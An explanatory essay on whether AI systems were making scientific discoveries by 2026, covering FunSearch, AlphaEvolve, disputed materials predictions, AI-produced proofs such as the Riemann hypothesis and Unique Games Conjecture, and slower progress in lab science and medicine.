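Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, used a language model to search for mathematical discoveries. The researchers wrote a program that builds a solution to a problem, but left one function for the model to write. They also wrote a scorer, which runs the program and rates what it builds. FunSearch gave the model some of the best versions of that function so far, and the model wrote a new one. If the new version scored well, FunSearch kept it as an example for later attempts. This loop repeated up to millions of times. Because the scorer filtered out failures, the method could work even when nearly all of the model's attempts were wrong.

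One of the problems was to find the largest possible cap set, which is a set of points with no three on a line, chosen from a grid in which every coordinate has three possible values. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512. This is easy to verify because any two points determine the third on their line, so a computer needs only about 131,000 checks to cover every pair.

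AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, ran the same kind of loop with stronger models that could rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. A method from 1970 takes only 46, but unlike AlphaEvolve's, it fails when the entries are themselves matrices, which is the case that matters for multiplying large matrices quickly.

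Both systems found something new that a computer could check. But people chose the problems and wrote the programs that scored the answers, so neither system could help with a question whose answers nobody knew how to score.

### Claims that specialists cut down

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network trained on known crystals, had predicted 2.2 million new ones. About 380,000 looked stable enough to try making. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and reported in 2024 that they found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds were minor variations on known ones, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

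A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had reported making 41 new materials in 17 days, using stability data that came partly from Google DeepMind. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists reanalysed its measurements and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. GNoME's list may still help chemists choose what to try, but a predicted crystal counts as a discovery only once someone has made it and identified it correctly.

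Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, was closer to what Altman had described, because scientists gave it a research goal in ordinary language. Agents built on the Gemini 2.0 model then proposed hypotheses, criticised them and ranked them in a tournament. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. Two days later, its top-ranked answer was that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. Penadés's team had spent years establishing this but had not yet published it. The result was impressive, but it wasn't new knowledge, because the team already knew it. Penadés also told New Scientist that the parts of the answer had already been published in different papers.

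OpenAI made a worse mistake that October. Kevin Weil, one of its vice-presidents, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks these problems, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the answers, which is useful work for an assistant but does not produce new knowledge. Bloom called the post a "dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Such gaps in the site's records were common. Quanta Magazine (2026) counted 111 problems that the site changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of their solutions were also years old.

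OpenAI was more careful a month later in "Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5", a collection of case studies written with outside scientists. It included four new results in mathematics, all of which the human authors checked. In immunology, GPT-5 was given an unpublished chart showing a change in human immune cells. Within minutes it identified a likely cause and proposed an experiment to test it. OpenAI said that GPT-5 did not run projects or solve scientific problems by itself. At the end of 2025, then, a general model could contribute to a discovery, but experts still had to supervise it closely.

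### The proofs of 2026

In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved one of the Erdős problems more or less autonomously. By September, Litt (2026) was describing AI systems in *A beginning for mathematics* as "autonomously resolving major open questions", three years after they had been unable to add two numbers reliably.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI included a complete proof in the formal language Lean. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.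 An average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many unknowns, where each rule links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some solution obeys every rule, a computer can find one quickly by guessing one value and following the consequences. The conjecture says that once even the best solution may break a few rules, it is NP-hard just to tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold from puzzles where hardly any can. As far as anyone knows, this means that a computer would be hopelessly slow at it in practice.

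This has consequences for many other problems. One is dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

The proof came with a Lean certificate, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, thought the proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

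The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on it with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly the square root of x. For x = 10<sup>16</sup>, the limit is something like 100 million, compared with about 279 trillion primes. One of OpenAI's October papers had already proved a weaker limit of about x<sup>7/8</sup>, which allows an error of around 100 trillion for the same x.

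This proof was too long to referee in the usual way. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it in a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several separate programs then checked the raw proof, including two that come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

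djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the whole wave by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. One might suspect that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can hunt for by trial and error, but these made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems. They made up a quarter of human results over the past decade. The ranking does favour famous problems, which are also the ones AI companies most want to solve, so AI has probably resolved a smaller share of open questions in mathematics as a whole. Even so, Altman's 2025 guess that AIs would be discovering things in 2026 was right.

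### How much did people contribute?

A result from November shows how little people sometimes need to do. Suppose you want the cheapest set of cables that connects every town on a list, and you know the price of each possible cable between them. Computer scientists call the answer a minimum spanning tree. Computers find one very quickly, but nobody knew whether a method without random choices could do it in linear time, where the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song settled this in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026).

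People had posed the problem decades earlier, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it, so the AI did not have to find a question worth asking. But Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as writing that the main ideas for the answer were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a publicly available model, then verified, simplified and clarified the proof.

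This comes very close to what Altman described, although the new paper mainly adds to what people know about the problem, and the practical gain is tiny. The best earlier method exceeded linear time by a factor that stays below five for any network that could physically exist. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they proved to be as fast as any that works by comparing prices, up to a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast that was.

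Alpöge did much more of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Torres contrasts the months of repeated expert guidance behind the proof with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in a simpler mathematical setting and steered the search towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

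A mathematician also guided the AI behind a Google DeepMind result from 2 December. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If you allow the square root of −5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and in the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group should occur. A team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case of Cohen and Lenstra's conjecture under Carlo Pagano's guidance, and a computer checked the main theorems, Radar Digital reported. Because a specialist steered the work, Altman's softer 2025 wording, that AIs may assist humans in making discoveries, describes it better than "goes off" does.

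### Is a proof the same as knowledge?

Many mathematicians doubt that solving problems is the right goal. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that the purpose of mathematics is understanding and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. In their view, companies that treat famous problems as a benchmark pursue solutions at the expense of understanding.

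Tao, who signed the statement, had described one way this does harm. Tao (2026) wrote that good open problems are running out, much as a country beside an ocean can run short of drinking water. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most of these problems teach nothing. If an AI solves a good problem and people learn nothing from the solution, they lose a chance to develop new ideas by working on it. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had made the underlying point in June in support of a declaration on AI in mathematics: "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding" (IMA, *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*).

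People can still come to understand a proof after AI has produced it. Human experts had unpacked the weaker result on the primes within two weeks of OpenAI's October release, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The full Riemann hypothesis will take much longer. Aaronson argues that human understanding should remain central, partly because mathematicians will find new uses, some practical, for the ideas in the October papers once they understand them.

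The medallists' objection is a serious criticism of how AI companies do mathematics, but it doesn't make Altman's forecast wrong. A newly proved theorem counts as new knowledge even if its proof is unreadable. Mathematicians can also use such a result straight away. They had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems now hold without that assumption. The objection has more force against the thread's promise of discoveries "for you", because someone who receives 17 million lines of Lean learns that the hypothesis is true but not why.

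### Discoveries outside mathematics

Few of these proofs have any practical use so far. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI, a few hours apart, proved a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic quantities a computer can calculate quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that, for now, the result interests mostly complexity theorists.

Theoretical physics is the most similar field, since physicists can also check much of it on paper. In February 2026 OpenAI and a group of physicists published a formula for a type of gluon interaction that textbooks had generally treated as impossible. Gluons are the particles that bind quarks together. GPT-5.2 guessed the general formula from simpler cases that the physicists had worked out by hand, and another OpenAI model proved it.

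One of the clearest laboratory results of 2026 came the same month from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which wanted a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, Ginkgo's robots carried them out, and the model used the measurements to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures, the cost of making a widely used test protein was 40% below the previous best. The process was much like FunSearch's, with a robotic laboratory in place of the scorer. The recipe is new and confirmed by experiment, but the discovery is modest because OpenAI and Ginkgo showed the saving for only that one protein, and people still had to prepare materials and look after the equipment.

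Experiments are the main reason such work is slow. A computer can score a program in seconds, but a chemistry experiment has to run until the reaction finishes, and its ingredients cost money. Measurements are also noisy and easy to misread, as the dispute over A-Lab showed, and nothing can certify them the way Lean certifies proofs.

Progress in medicine is even slower. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on it. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients across four groups, too few to establish that the drug works. That would require larger trials, which a faster model would not shorten.
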